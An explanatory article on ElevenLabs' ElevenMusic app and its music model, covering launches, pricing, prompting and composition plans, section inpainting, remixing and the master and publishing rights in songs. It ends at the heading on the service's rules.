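# ElevenMusic: ElevenLabs' app for creating, streaming and remixing AI music

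## What ElevenMusic is and how it was launched

ElevenMusic is a consumer music service from ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic voices. It runs as an iPhone and iPad app and as a website. A user can describe a song in a few words and get a finished recording with vocals, lyrics and instruments, or start from someone else's track and ask for a version in another genre or at another tempo. Users can also listen to music, publish their songs and, under some conditions, earn money from them. The service is free to start, and a Pro subscription costs $9.99 a month. ElevenLabs released the app on 1 April 2026 and relaunched the service on 29 April, this time as a place where fans take part in the music they hear.

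ElevenLabs was founded in 2022 and has headquarters in London and New York. Its software reads text aloud, clones voices, dubs videos and answers customer-service calls. On 4 February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion in a round led by the venture firm Sequoia Capital. This was its Series D (start-ups letter their funding rounds in order), though PYMNTS called it a Series C in *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up*. The Series C raised $180 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion in January 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*. More investors, including BlackRock and the actor Jamie Foxx, joined the Series D in May and took it past $550 million, according to Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest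 in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026). The research firm Sacra also lists a $300 million sale of employees' shares, which ElevenLabs announced on 30 September at a valuation of $22 billion, with the money going to staff rather than the company.

### How a music model works, and who owns a song

A music-generating model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into sound. Its makers train it on a very large number of recordings, adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its output is close to real music of the kind they want. Those numbers come to encode general patterns, such as the drums that go with disco, how a chorus builds from a verse, and how a tired voice sounds on a long vowel. When someone asks for a slow country song about a lost dog, the program uses these patterns to compute new audio rather than splicing together stored songs. The same prompt entered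 twice will normally give two different results. ElevenMusic takes 30 to 60 seconds to return a full track with vocals, according to a May 2026 guide from AI Musicpreneur, whose author has a partnership with ElevenLabs.

What such a model can do depends on the recordings it was trained on, so musicians want to know who gave permission to use them. ElevenLabs describes its model as fully licensed. Understanding that claim, or any claim about who may do what with a song, requires knowing a few terms.

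Recorded music carries two copyrights. One, called the master, covers a particular recorded performance. The other, called publishing, covers the song's melody and words. When a singer records a cover of an old song, the recording is a new master but the song keeps its existing publishing right, so two sets of owners may have a say in what happens to the recording.

Different businesses manage each right. A record label usually pays for and promotes recordings, and owns or controls the masters. A music publisher represents songwriters, licenses their songs and collects the money owed for their use. A distributor delivers finished recordings to Spotify, Apple Music and other streaming services, often without owning any part of them. Many musicians without a label use a distributor such as TuneCore.

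A company that wants permission to train on a song therefore needs it from the owners of both the master and the publishing rights. ElevenLabs' first two music deals were with Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors, and Kobalt, a publisher. Billboard reported in August 2025 that artists and songwriters could initially take part only if Merlin's members and Kobalt together controlled all of a song's master and publishing rights. This excluded any song with a co-writer at another publisher.

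### From background music to fans

ElevenMusic, written as one word, is ElevenLabs' consumer service, which runs on a model called Eleven Music, written as two. Three launches have had nearly the same name, and the press has confused them. ElevenLabs also mixes the two spellings in its App Store listing, which has "ElevenMusic" in the title and "Eleven Music" in the description.

ElevenLabs released the music model before the app, putting it on its website on 5 August 2025. Music Business Worldwide reported that the model could produce tracks within minutes in any genre, with or without vocals, and in many languages. ElevenLabs promised in its press release that customers could make broad commercial use of the output. Under that month's terms, a free account could generate 11 minutes of music a month but not download any of it. Starter, the cheapest paid plan, allowed 30 minutes of generation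 and 30 minutes of downloads a month.

Kobalt told its songwriters in an email obtained by Billboard that the aim was to help power "a scalable, AI-driven production music library" for studios, brands and creators. Production music is stock music used in the background of adverts, corporate films and television segments. Kobalt also mentioned novelty songs and music that people could safely use in social media posts. It assured its writers that the model would add income alongside the normal uses of their songs and would not replace them.

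Between launching the model and the app, ElevenLabs released *The Eleven Album* in January 2026 and opened a Music Marketplace in March. The album showcased rap, pop, R&B, electronic dance music and film-style scoring that participating artists made with the model. In the marketplace, people could offer their generated tracks for licensing. By March, users had created more than 14 million tracks with the model, according to company figures reported by Music Business Worldwide.

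The iOS app followed on 1 April. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile* described an app laid out much like an ordinary streaming app, with top charts, new releases, and stations for moods such as Focus and Late Night. Suno and Udio are the two best-known rival song generators. A free user could generate up to seven songs a day, choosing the length, the style of writing and whether to include lyrics. The app already let people find other users' songs and remix them with a text prompt, and each remix counted toward the seven. Pro cost $9.99 a month or $95.90 a year and allowed 500 tracks a month.

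Users could already remix music on the service when ElevenLabs relaunched it on 29 April. The company added a group of artists to remix, a second album made for the purpose, and a promise that people who published on the service could earn from it. It also directed users to the web as well as the app. The main change was in how it pitched the service. Billboard wrote that the business plan appeared to have shifted significantly, from professional clients seeking library music to everyday music fans. ElevenLabs' announcement, *Introducing ElevenMusic*, called the service "a fan engagement layer" through which artists could involve their audience in making the music.

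ElevenLabs kept selling music to businesses under other product names while it built the consumer service, so "pivot", PYMNTS's word for the relaunch, is too strong. The company had also begun to turn towards fans before 29 April. In the App Store listing published before the first release, ElevenLabs (2026) was already addressing "everyday music lovers" and advertising an "indie-first catalog".

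### The 4,000 artists and the second album

ElevenLabs said that the relaunched service had "over 4,000 independent and emerging artists already creating on the platform". Other outlets described the figure differently. Billboard wrote of about 4,000 human artists, most of them emerging acts, whose music users could stream or remix. AI Musicpreneur described a discovery feed of more than 4,000 tracks, rather than artists.

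By ElevenLabs' own wording, the 4,000 figure counts artists who were making music on ElevenMusic, not tracks or acts that had signed a contract to supply their existing records. Every track on the platform is built on ElevenLabs' music model, according to the company's May 2026 help page *What is ElevenMusic?*, and AI Musicpreneur explained that a user's artist profile goes live when they first publish something. So "artist" here probably mostly means a person who had published at least one song through the service. Some were surely working musicians, but ElevenLabs gave no rule in its announcement for who counts, and the figure is not evidence of a catalogue of conventional recordings that fans could remix.

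*Eleven Album Vol. 2* has eight tracks, which ElevenLabs picked for the app and meant for users to remix. Music Business Worldwide listed the performers as Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. The executive producer was Roahn "Firstborn" Hylton, who has worked with Nicki Minaj and Ariana Grande. Hylton said that real artists made the songs and real singers performed the vocals, so AI was used somewhere in the production but did not generate whole songs from prompts.

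The first volume relied on famous artists such as Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel. For the second, ElevenLabs turned to songwriters and producers who had worked on major records without becoming stars. That suits a remix service better, since less famous acts have more to gain from strangers remixing their songs. Kevin Jonas Sr., a music manager, made roughly this argument in the launch announcement, saying that fans want to step into a song and not only listen to it. Jonas manages Danger Twins, so he was speaking as a participant in the project.

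### ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative and the API

ElevenLabs now sells access to the same music technology in three forms, and people who pay for the wrong one can't transfer the money to another. ElevenMusic is the consumer service. ElevenCreative is a production tool for creators and businesses, with music alongside voiceover, sound effects and video. The ElevenAPI lets developers' own software request music automatically, for instance inside a game. In June 2026 all three ran on Music v2, the model's second major version, according to ElevenLabs' *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*.

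ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative can both generate a full song with vocals. White (2026), in *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*, distinguishes them by what happens to the music afterwards. White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic, describes it as a tool for a songwriter who wants to keep working on a song, and ElevenCreative as a tool for someone who needs music of the right length for a video, an advert or a podcast introduction.

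ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative each have features that the other lacks. Only ElevenMusic lets users remix tracks from its community of independent artists, edit songs section by section in Composer (introduced on 25 August 2026), and write with Muse, a conversational co-writer (introduced on 27 August). It can also save a finished track straight to SoundCloud. ElevenCreative can score a video automatically and offers what the company calls finetunes. According to *Eleven Music*, ElevenLabs' documentation for the model, a customer uploads their own tracks and, after five to ten minutes, gets a version of the model that imitates their instruments, tempo and production style.

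ElevenMusic requires a separate account and subscription from ElevenLabs. An ElevenMusic Pro plan adds no credits to an ElevenLabs account, and ElevenLabs credits can't be used in ElevenMusic. The terms on commercial use also differ. White describes music from ElevenCreative as licensed for nearly all commercial purposes but makes no such general statement about ElevenMusic.

A fourth product may add to the confusion. On 10 September 2026 ElevenLabs (2026) announced its first agreement with a major label, Universal Music Group, and said it was developing a new platform where fans could remix songs by participating Universal artists. The announcement describes the platform as a separate future launch and does not add Universal's artists to ElevenMusic.

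### Prices and limits since April

Pro has cost $9.99 a month since the app came out. A yearly subscription costs $95.90, or $7.99 a month, evidently the figure that the App Store listing showed next to the annual plan. What Pro includes has changed more than once.

| Date | Free plan | Pro plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | 7 songs a day, remixes included | 500 tracks a month; more than 500 GB of storage | Music Business Worldwide |
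| May 2026 | 7 songs a day | 500 tracks a month | PYMNTS |
| May 2026 | 5 songs a day, one variation each; 5 GB of storage | 400 songs a month, up to four variations each; 100 GB of storage | AI Musicpreneur |
| By 9 June 2026 | 5 tracks a day | 400 tracks a month; 10 WAV downloads a month | ElevenLabs |
| 11 September 2026 | 5 lossless downloads a day | 400 lossless downloads a month | Mulliner |

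ElevenLabs cut both allowances some time between 1 April and 9 June. The two May reports disagree, and PYMNTS may have repeated the figures from the first launch. By June, *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?*, a page in ElevenLabs' help centre, listed the lower numbers. Pro subscribers lost a fifth of their monthly tracks, and free users lost two songs a day. A free user who used the full allowance every day could still make about 150 songs a month, so few people will need Pro for the number of songs alone. In June the paid plan also included extra style packs, cover art, song analytics, a tool for separating a track into layers such as vocals and drums, and the right to earn royalties.

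The September row lists limits on downloading songs rather than on making them. *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026) announced a new default model for ElevenMusic and new allowances for lossless downloads, which are audio files that lose no detail to compression. Pro subscribers could now download 400 songs a month in WAV, a lossless format, up from ten, and free users could download five a day. These allowances exactly match June's generation limits, with one download for every song a user could make, which suggests that ElevenLabs had not changed the generation limits.

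That is an inference, and the June figures remain the latest generation limits that ElevenLabs has plainly stated. In the product comparison of 23 November, which the company updated on 30 November, White confirms the free tier and the $9.99 price but does not say how many songs users can generate. Readers may want to check the allowance on the pricing page before subscribing.

ElevenMusic appears to have no Android app. In June, ElevenLabs described the app as iOS-only, and in late November White directed readers only to the App Store and the website. The company's main app, for synthetic voices, is available on Android, but ElevenLabs lists Eleven Music among the features it lacks. Android users have to open ElevenMusic in a browser.

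## Making and editing a song

Users make songs in Studio, the part of the ElevenMusic app and website that takes prompts. Studio requires a free account, but anyone can browse the public feed without one. Wieduwilt says in *How to Use ElevenMusic*, a walkthrough on the AI Musicpreneur site, that it takes about ten minutes to go from signing up to publishing a song. The walkthrough predates several tools that ElevenLabs added in August 2026, so some buttons may have moved.

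To make the slow country song about a lost dog, the user first describes the sound, either by tapping ready-made keywords for genre, mood and energy or by typing a description. Wieduwilt thinks a list of keywords gives the model clearer direction than a sentence, based on personal experience rather than a measured comparison, and had good results with "pop, soul, folk, female vocals, mellow, laid-back, melancholic, warm, ethereal". A similar list for the dog song might be "country, male vocals, acoustic guitar, pedal steel, slow, lonesome, warm".

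Lyrics go in a separate Lyrics field. If the user pastes in a finished lyric, the app builds the music around it. If the field is empty, the app writes the lyrics from the prompt, using a language model chosen with a selector called Writing Engine. Deep uses a model from xAI and aims for more nuanced lyrics, Fast uses one from OpenAI, and Auto leaves the choice to the app. So another company's model apparently writes the words, and ElevenLabs' model turns them into singing. The selector probably doesn't matter when the user has supplied a complete lyric.

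The last two settings are duration, which Wieduwilt says can be 15 seconds to five minutes or Auto, and a switch for leaving out vocals. The user then presses Generate. Free accounts get one version per request and Pro accounts get up to four, which helps because the first version is often not the best. The app's allowance is measured in songs, not minutes, so a 15-second test probably uses as much of it as a five-minute song.

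ElevenLabs has since added other ways to start a song. White mentions that users can apply a style to shape the sound, save their own styles, and upload a track they have already produced. The company released a feature called Vocals on 22 July and one called References on 23 July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* (2026).

### Which controls belong to which product

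ElevenLabs documents music generation in ElevenCreative and the API in much more detail than in the consumer app. A lot of advice about "Eleven Music" therefore describes buttons that ElevenMusic users won't find. The comparison below uses Wieduwilt and ElevenLabs' Composer announcement for the app, ElevenLabs' *Music* for ElevenCreative, and ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* for the API.

| Control | ElevenMusic (the app) | ElevenCreative | API |
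|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 15 seconds to 5 minutes, or Auto | 3 seconds to 10 minutes, or Auto | 3 seconds to 10 minutes |
| Lyrics | Separate field, or by section in Composer | In the prompt or a text box for each section | In the text of each section |
| Leaving out vocals | Switch | "Instrumental only" in the prompt | "Vocals" in the list of unwanted styles |
| Choice of lyric-writing model | Auto, Deep or Fast | None documented | None documented |
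| List of unwanted styles | None documented | For the track or a section | Up to 50 for each section |
| Editing one section | Composer | Section editor | Inpainting |
| How closely a section follows its neighbours | None documented | None documented | Low, medium or high |

The five-minute figure for the app's limit comes from a guide written before Music v2.5. ElevenCreative had the same limit in June but now allows ten minutes, so the app's limit may have risen too.

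ElevenCreative also accepts an Audio Reference, a clip of up to about 30 seconds, such as a voice memo of someone humming, that guides the sound of a new song. ElevenLabs says that the model picks up features such as tempo, mood and instrumentation without copying the recording, and that results are less reliable when the request is very different from the clip, such as a rap track from a jazz reference. The company says in one place that the feature is available on every plan, and in another that it is only available on paid plans.

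### Describing a song's structure

With an ordinary prompt, the model determines how long the verse lasts and when the chorus starts, but the user can influence this by describing the arrangement. *Best practices*, ElevenLabs' prompting guide for ElevenCreative, recommends describing it in order, for example "just" a drum loop at first, then a bassline after four bars, then the voice. Without the word "just", the model tends to add other instruments. Prompts can also include times, such as "lyrics begin at 15 seconds".

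Developers who use the API can specify a song more exactly by sending a composition plan, which lists the song's sections in playing order and is written in JSON, a standard text format. A request contains either a prompt or a plan, but not both. The API can also draft a plan from a prompt, and the developer can edit the plan before generating any audio.

ElevenLabs calls each section a chunk. A plan can have up to 30 chunks of 3 to 120 seconds each, but the whole song can last at most ten minutes, so if a plan uses all 30 chunks, they can average at most 20 seconds each.

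Each chunk that generates new music specifies:

- its text, which holds the section's name and any lyrics
- its duration in thousandths of a second
- up to 50 styles to include
- up to 50 styles to avoid
- its context adherence, meaning how closely it should follow the chunks around it

Context adherence is high by default, which suits a verse that should flow into a chorus. Developers can lower it to let the model create a sudden contrast. Styles must be in English, though lyrics can be in any language.

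The first chunk has the most influence, because its styles set the genre and tone of the whole song. ElevenLabs recommends at least six or seven styles in the early chunks, until the direction is clear. Later chunks can then describe only what changes.

ElevenLabs gives the example of a pop song at 120 beats per minute, so each beat lasts half a second. If the song is in 4/4, the usual metre for pop, each bar has four beats and lasts 2 seconds, so a 16-second section has eight bars.

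| Section | Starts at | Length | Bars | Some wanted styles | Some unwanted styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse 1 | 0:00 | 16 seconds | 8 | upbeat pop, light drums, 120 BPM, C major | dark, slow tempo |
| Verse 2 | 0:16 | 16 seconds | 8 | steady drum beat, bass joins in | sparse, quiet |
| Pre-chorus | 0:32 | 8 seconds | 4 | rising synth melody, driving drums | dropping out |
| Chorus | 0:40 | 16 seconds | 8 | anthemic vocals, layered synths | minimal, stripped back |
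| Outro | 0:56 | 8 seconds | 4 | drums softening, gentle ending | vocals, abrupt ending |

The song lasts 64 seconds, or 32 bars. Only the first chunk specifies the tempo and key. The styles in later chunks shape the arrangement. The bass enters in the second verse, the drums intensify before the chorus, and the instruments thin out at the end.

Bar lengths also show how many words will fit. Each verse in the example has four lines of lyrics in eight bars, so each line gets two bars, or four seconds. Eight lines of the same length would have to be sung twice as fast to fit into those 16 seconds.

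Other tempos give less convenient numbers. In 4/4, the length of a bar in seconds is 240 divided by the beats per minute. At 90 beats per minute, a bar lasts about 2.67 seconds and eight bars last 21,333 milliseconds. Setting the section to 20 seconds would leave it half a bar short, and the model would have to compensate for the missing beats. ElevenLabs says that the model follows a stated tempo precisely enough for users to layer its output with other recordings. It has not published measurements, so a developer who needs exact bar lines would need to check them in an audio editor.

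In a chunk's text, square brackets hold the section's name, round brackets hold sounds to sing, such as "ooh", and curly braces hold short cues, such as a guitar solo. ElevenLabs gives "(soft female vocals)" as an example of a mistake, because a description of the voice belongs in the list of styles. But in ElevenCreative's editor, users put cues such as "[drum fill]" in square brackets, so text copied from one product to the other may need changing.

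### Replacing one part of a song

With inpainting, the model regenerates one part of a song and leaves the rest alone. This lets a user fix a weak part without risking the good ones, which would also change if the model generated the whole song again. The term comes from picture restoration, where it means filling in a damaged area to match what surrounds it.

ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* describes how this works in the API. Suppose the 64-second pop song is fine except for the pre-chorus, which runs from second 32 to second 40.

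1. The developer stores the song with ElevenLabs, either by asking for this when generating it or by uploading an audio file. The song gets an identification number.
2. The developer writes a new plan with three chunks. The first points to seconds 0 to 32 of the stored song and the last to seconds 40 to 64. The middle chunk has new lyrics, new styles and a duration of 8 seconds.
3. The API inserts the two stored slices unchanged and generates music for the gap. With context adherence on high, the model tries to match the new part to the music on both sides.

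The new part doesn't have to be as long as the old one. An eight-bar pre-chorus would take 16 seconds, and the stored chorus would start 8 seconds later. Changing the tempo takes more care. At 100 beats per minute, a bar lasts 2.4 seconds, so four bars need 9.6 seconds. The listener will also hear the song slow down and then speed up again.

ElevenLabs gives other examples of the same method. One starts with a minute of Berlin club techno, keeps seconds 10 to 50, and adds a new 30-second introduction and a new 30-second ending, for a total of 100 seconds. Another makes a guitar loop from a five-second slice, a generated three-second bridge, and the same slice again. The bridge leads from the end of the slice back to its beginning, so a producer can keep the loop running indefinitely by repeating only the first eight seconds.

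A developer can also base new music on stored audio without inserting the audio itself, which ElevenLabs calls conditioning. The new chunk follows a slice of up to 30 seconds, at a strength set from low to extra high. Because the first chunk influences all the others, conditioning that chunk alone can give an entire new song the character of an old one.

### Composer, Muse and Sounds

Composer lets people do this kind of editing without writing code. Music Business Worldwide noted that Music v2 could already regenerate part of a track, and that Composer is a dedicated editor built around this ability. ElevenLabs hasn't said whether Composer writes composition plans internally, but Composer's controls are similar to those in the API.

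Users can start from lyrics, an existing track, a prompt or a blank page. According to ElevenLabs' *Composer*, each section has its own style, tempo, energy, instrumentation, key and duration. In the dog song, a user might rewrite one line of the second verse and regenerate only that verse to hear the new words. Users can also change the structure by doubling the chorus, replacing the bridge or adding an outro.

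Composer can make several takes of a section for the user to compare side by side. This is probably its most useful feature, since people often know a chorus is wrong before they know how to fix it. ElevenLabs did not say in the announcement whether each take counts against the user's song allowance.

ElevenCreative also has a section editor, but its edits don't change the audio until the user clicks Generate. The model then creates a new version of the song with all the edits. ElevenLabs often sees people start with about 30 seconds and add one section at a time. This saves money in ElevenCreative, where the price depends on length. In ElevenMusic, the main benefit is that users can settle the sound before writing the rest.

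Muse, the conversational co-writer, takes a user from an idea to a finished track, according to White. It is for people who are still working out what their song is, whereas ElevenCreative's text box takes instructions for editing an existing song, such as "Make the chorus more energetic". Someone who knows only that they want a sad song about a lost dog could start in Muse and move to Composer once they had something to edit.

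Sounds is for people who build tracks from smaller pieces. It launched on 13 August as a free library of loops and vocal chops, which are short fragments cut from singing. Mulliner writes in *Sounds on ElevenMusic* that anyone can browse and preview the library, and that downloading requires only a free account. If nothing fits, users can generate a sound by describing it, either as a single instrument or as a layered loop. They get some free generations each day.

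Every sound generated this way goes into the public library, where other users can find and download it, so a producer who wants a drum loop that nobody else has would need to make it elsewhere. Mulliner presents the sharing as an advantage because the library grows as people use it.

ElevenLabs advises users making loops in ElevenCreative to give the number of bars, the tempo and the key, and then list what to leave out. Its example for a drum break includes the phrase "no melody — just drums". The advice may well help in Sounds too, though ElevenLabs wrote it for ElevenCreative.

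### How a text-to-music model produces sound

ElevenLabs does not appear to have published the architecture of its music model. The announcements of v2 and v2.5 describe features and sound quality but include no technical paper. Text-to-music models generally work as follows, though ElevenLabs' model may differ in any detail.

CD-quality audio has 44,100 numbers per second for each of two stereo channels, so a three-minute song contains almost 16 million. Generating them one by one would be very slow, so developers usually first train a compressor, a neural network that reduces sound to a much shorter series of codes and can turn the codes back into sound. The music model then only has to produce the codes.

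To link words and music, developers pair the training recordings with descriptions such as "country", "lonesome" or "pedal steel". When a user enters a prompt, another network converts the text into numbers that steer the model towards suitable codes.

There are two common ways to generate the codes. An autoregressive model works through the song in order, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. It calculates how likely each possible next code is, picks one partly at random, adds it to the series and repeats. A diffusion model starts with random noise across a whole stretch of music and gradually removes it until music is left. Both methods involve randomness, so a Pro user can get four different songs from one prompt.

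Inpainting suits diffusion models better than autoregressive ones. A diffusion model can hold the good parts fixed and remove noise only from the gap, guided by the music on both sides. A basic autoregressive model uses only what came earlier, so its new bridge might not fit the chorus that follows. *Arrange, Inpaint, and Refine*, a 2024 research paper, addresses this by adding a small trainable component to an existing autoregressive model and training it with parts of the music hidden, which allows it to fill gaps.

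ElevenLabs' inpainting feature therefore doesn't prove that the model is autoregressive or that it uses diffusion. The strong influence of the first chunk doesn't prove it either. That influence would make sense in an autoregressive model, but a diffusion model that produced one section after another could behave the same way.

### What changed between versions

The first version, from August 2025, already took detailed requests. A sample prompt in ElevenLabs' launch post, *Eleven Music is Here*, was for a jam-band song about driving a big yellow school bus through New York, with two long guitar solos. Developers could also edit sections of a song through an inpainting API before v2 came out in 2026.

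ElevenLabs released Music v2 on 26 May 2026. The company's *Introducing Music v2* says that one song can now move from opera to heavy metal and back, sustain fast rap, and include sound effects without losing coherence. It also promises better inpainting, more reliable results across languages, and full songs built section by section. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* repeats these claims without reporting any tests of its own.

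Finetunes, the customised versions of the model that ElevenCreative offers, did not carry over from v1 to v2. The June version of ElevenLabs' *Music* warned customers to plan for this, when v2 was not yet available through the API. The format of composition plans also changed, so developers have to rewrite old ones. In an earlier version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, lyrics had their own list, whereas a v2 chunk combines the section's name, the lyrics and short cues in one text field.

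In September, Mulliner promised that v2.5 would bring richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments and greater depth. According to ElevenLabs' documentation, v2.5 also follows prompts better but has the same capabilities as v2, so the upgrade is mainly about quality. ElevenMusic now uses v2.5 by default, but ElevenCreative customers still start with v2 and have to select v2.5 from a menu.

Anyone with an account can check the features, such as whether a plan with ten minutes of music works. The claims about quality are harder to verify. "Richer" and "more natural" are ElevenLabs' own descriptions, and the company published no listening tests or scores with either release. The easiest check is to run the same prompt several times through v2 and v2.5 in ElevenCreative and ask someone else to choose between the results without knowing which version made them. A single pair of songs would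 show very little, because two songs from the same version can differ just as much.

### When the song comes out wrong

Bland results usually come from a prompt that leaves too much open. ElevenLabs' prompting guide lists five things every song needs: genre, mood, instrumentation, tempo and production era. If the user doesn't choose one of them, the model uses the most statistically likely option, or "the most average one". The keywords for the dog song cover genre, mood and instruments, but they give only a vague tempo ("slow") and no production era. Adding "70 BPM" and "1970s Nashville recording" would fill both gaps.

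ElevenLabs says that technical terms such as "close-mic'd" and "tape saturation" also change the mix audibly, and that people who don't know the vocabulary can describe a room instead, such as a stairwell. The company warns that longer prompts don't always give better songs, and suggests a few evocative words for anyone who wants to be surprised. It makes sense to start with a short prompt, listen to the result, and then add detail to fix whatever was wrong. All this advice is for ElevenCreative. ElevenMusic runs on the same family of models, so most of the advice should carry over, but ElevenLabs doesn't promise that.

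If the voice has the wrong mood, Wieduwilt recommends switching the Writing Engine to Deep and adding more specific mood keywords. The keywords seem more likely to help. As far as Wieduwilt describes it, the Writing Engine changes the lyrics, and sadder words won't necessarily produce a sadder voice. ElevenLabs suggests naming the delivery directly, with words such as "whispered", "breathy", "belted" or "deadpan". If only the chorus sounds wrong, users can make a new take of it in Composer without changing the verses. For a song without vocals, Wieduwilt advises using the instrumental switch before generating, which is easier than removing vocals later.

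Songs sometimes stop too suddenly. In ElevenCreative, the user can add "abrupt ending" to the styles to exclude, either for the whole track or for its last section. The API example includes the same phrase in its outro's unwanted styles, along with a request for a gentle ending. The published descriptions of the consumer app include no such list, but a user can add an outro in Composer or extend the last section. A long lyric in a short song may also leave no time for an ending, and setting the duration to Auto should avoid this.

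Another group of problems comes from copyright rules. Users often want to ask for a song "like" a famous singer's, and ElevenLabs doesn't allow it. The 9 October version of ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* prohibits prompts that contain:

- the real or stage name of any artist or songwriter, living or dead
- the title of any song or album
- the name of any record label or music publisher
- a substantial or distinctive part of a song's lyrics, if a reasonable person would think the user meant that song

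The Decoder's *ElevenLabs launches Eleven Music* reported that users already could not enter real artists' names or well-known lyrics when the first version came out in August 2025. ElevenMusic has separate terms of use, so the October list may not apply exactly, but the list is a good guide to what ElevenLabs wants to keep out.

Parts of the list are impossible to follow literally, because words such as "hello" and "yesterday" are also song titles. ElevenLabs presumably doesn't intend to punish anyone for using such words in a prompt, but only the rule on lyrics depends on what a reasonable person would think the user meant. The ban on artists' names has no exception for musicians who type their own.

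ElevenLabs uses software to enforce at least some of its terms. If a developer puts copyrighted material in the styles of a composition plan, the API rejects the plan and suggests an alternative. ElevenCreative checks every Audio Reference for copyrighted material before generating anything. ElevenLabs hasn't published how these checks work or how often they make mistakes.

Other companies have similar filters, so another generator may also reject a blocked prompt. Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?* says that the company's music generator, Stable Audio, screens each prompt before generating, and that the usual reason for a block is that the prompt names a real person. Google Cloud's *Lyria music generation prompt guide* says that Lyria checks for recitation and for attempts to evoke a particular artist.

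The usual remedy is to replace the artist's name with a description of the music. Instead of naming a country star, the user can ask for a deep male voice, brushed drums, a walking bass and a 1950s sound with slapback echo. Describing a style is allowed, but ElevenLabs forbids prompts meant to imitate a recording artist's voice in a way that could mislead people, even if the prompt doesn't name the artist. If lyrics are rejected, the user has to write new ones.

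## Listening to and remixing other people's songs

People can also use ElevenMusic just to listen. Every track in Explore, the discovery feed, has a one-click Remix button, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenMusic*, a May 2026 review by the same ElevenLabs partner who wrote the walkthrough. Listeners who are already signed in can use it to start changing a song right away.

Listeners can also use the charts and mood stations that came with the app released in April. The app's first listing on Product Hunt, a site where people post new products, advertised live stations and daily mixes too. ElevenLabs hasn't explained how a song gets into the charts, which matters to new artists hoping for listeners.

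On 18 June ElevenLabs added a personal playlist of 33 tracks that changes every Sunday. According to ElevenLabs' *Introducing Mixes on ElevenMusic*, the selection depends on what a user plays, saves, skips, likes and generates, so someone who keeps making slow country songs should hear more of them. Recommendation algorithms choose songs this way, though ElevenLabs contrasts the playlist with an "algorithmic radio feed". The practical difference is that the user gets a fixed list each week instead of an endless stream.

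Every track on the platform uses ElevenLabs' music model, so a fan who remixes a song is usually making an AI version of one that was already partly or wholly AI-generated.

### What a remix changes and what it keeps

Users can change a song's genre, tempo and arrangement (which instruments play and when), according to *ElevenMusic*, a short product description by ElevenLabs. In April, remixes counted towards the daily song limit, and ElevenLabs hasn't announced any change to that rule.

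ElevenLabs has said much less about what a remix keeps from the original song than about what it changes. A remix could keep the words, the melody, the singer's voice or some of the audio. Most people would expect a folk song turned into disco to keep at least the words and the tune, but the company doesn't promise this in any of its descriptions.

The July feature References bases a new song on the style of an uploaded one. Mulliner writes in *Introducing References* that it accepts tracks of 10 seconds to five minutes. ElevenLabs says in *What is Audio Reference?*, a help page for the model's paid plans, that the feature "does not copy or remix the uploaded audio", so the company seems to think of a remix as closer to the original than a song made from a reference. But it doesn't say how much closer, and its download rule, described below, doesn't make clear whether "reference" means remixes,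 songs made from references, or both.

Users can test what a remix keeps by picking a song with a clear chorus and a distinctive singer, asking only for a different genre, and listening for whether the words, tune and voice stay the same. Results vary, so it's worth doing this several times.

It's also unclear whether fans can edit someone else's song in Composer. ElevenLabs says Composer accepts "your own lyrics or track", which suggests that fans can't open other people's songs in it directly. They might be able to open a finished remix, which would let them rewrite the original artist's lyrics as well as change the sound.

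### Three ways to rework a song

A conventional remix starts from stems, the separate layers of a recording. A producer might keep the vocals and replace everything else. The remix still contains part of the original recording, so the producer needs permission from the owners of both the master and the publishing rights. Bandzoogle's *How to remix a song*, a guide from a company that builds websites for musicians, advises getting permission in writing before releasing the remix, even if few people have heard the original.

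Such permission usually has conditions. Under Unchained Music's *Remix License*, for example, the producer can make only one remix and has to:

- credit the original artist
- present the result as a remix and not as an original song
- keep the stems private
- add a meaningful creative contribution
- avoid uses that are obscene, defamatory or harmful to the artist's reputation

A cover uses a song's words and melody but none of the original audio, so it involves only the publishing right and is easier to license than a remix. Once a song has been released in the United States, anyone can record a cover for a set fee without asking the songwriter, as long as they don't change the song's basic melody or fundamental character.

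An AI remix can resemble either a cover or a conventional remix. If the model generates all the audio but keeps the words and tune, the remix is much like a cover. US copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so an imitation made from scratch doesn't infringe it. But turning a folk song into drum and bass may well change its fundamental character, in which case the set fee for covers wouldn't be enough and the songwriter would have to agree. The service also has to copy the original recording to feed it to the model, and that copy may need the master owner's permission even if none of the audio ends up in the remix.

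| | Conventional remix | Cover version | AI remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Stems | Words and melody | A finished track |
| Original audio in the result | Yes | No | Depends on the system |
| Involves the master right | Yes | No | Yes if it reuses audio, and possibly because the service copies the track |
| Involves the publishing right | Yes | Yes | Yes if it keeps the words or melody |

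A remix that keeps only a song's general style may involve neither right in the finished song, because copyright doesn't protect styles. Copyright doesn't protect the sound of a person's voice either, although some US states have other laws against using it commercially without consent.

A platform needs permission more than a fan at home does, because the platform copies the original, stores the remix and streams it to the public. The simplest way to get permission is to require everyone who publishes a song to agree to let others remix it. This works only if the uploader controls the rights. A singer with a co-writer or a label may not be able to agree on everyone's behalf.

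The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as the author of the output. Someone who made a song by typing a few keywords may therefore have no copyright they could use to stop a remix, and would have to rely on the platform's rules. If they wrote the lyrics themselves, they would still own those.

### The rules on ElevenMusic

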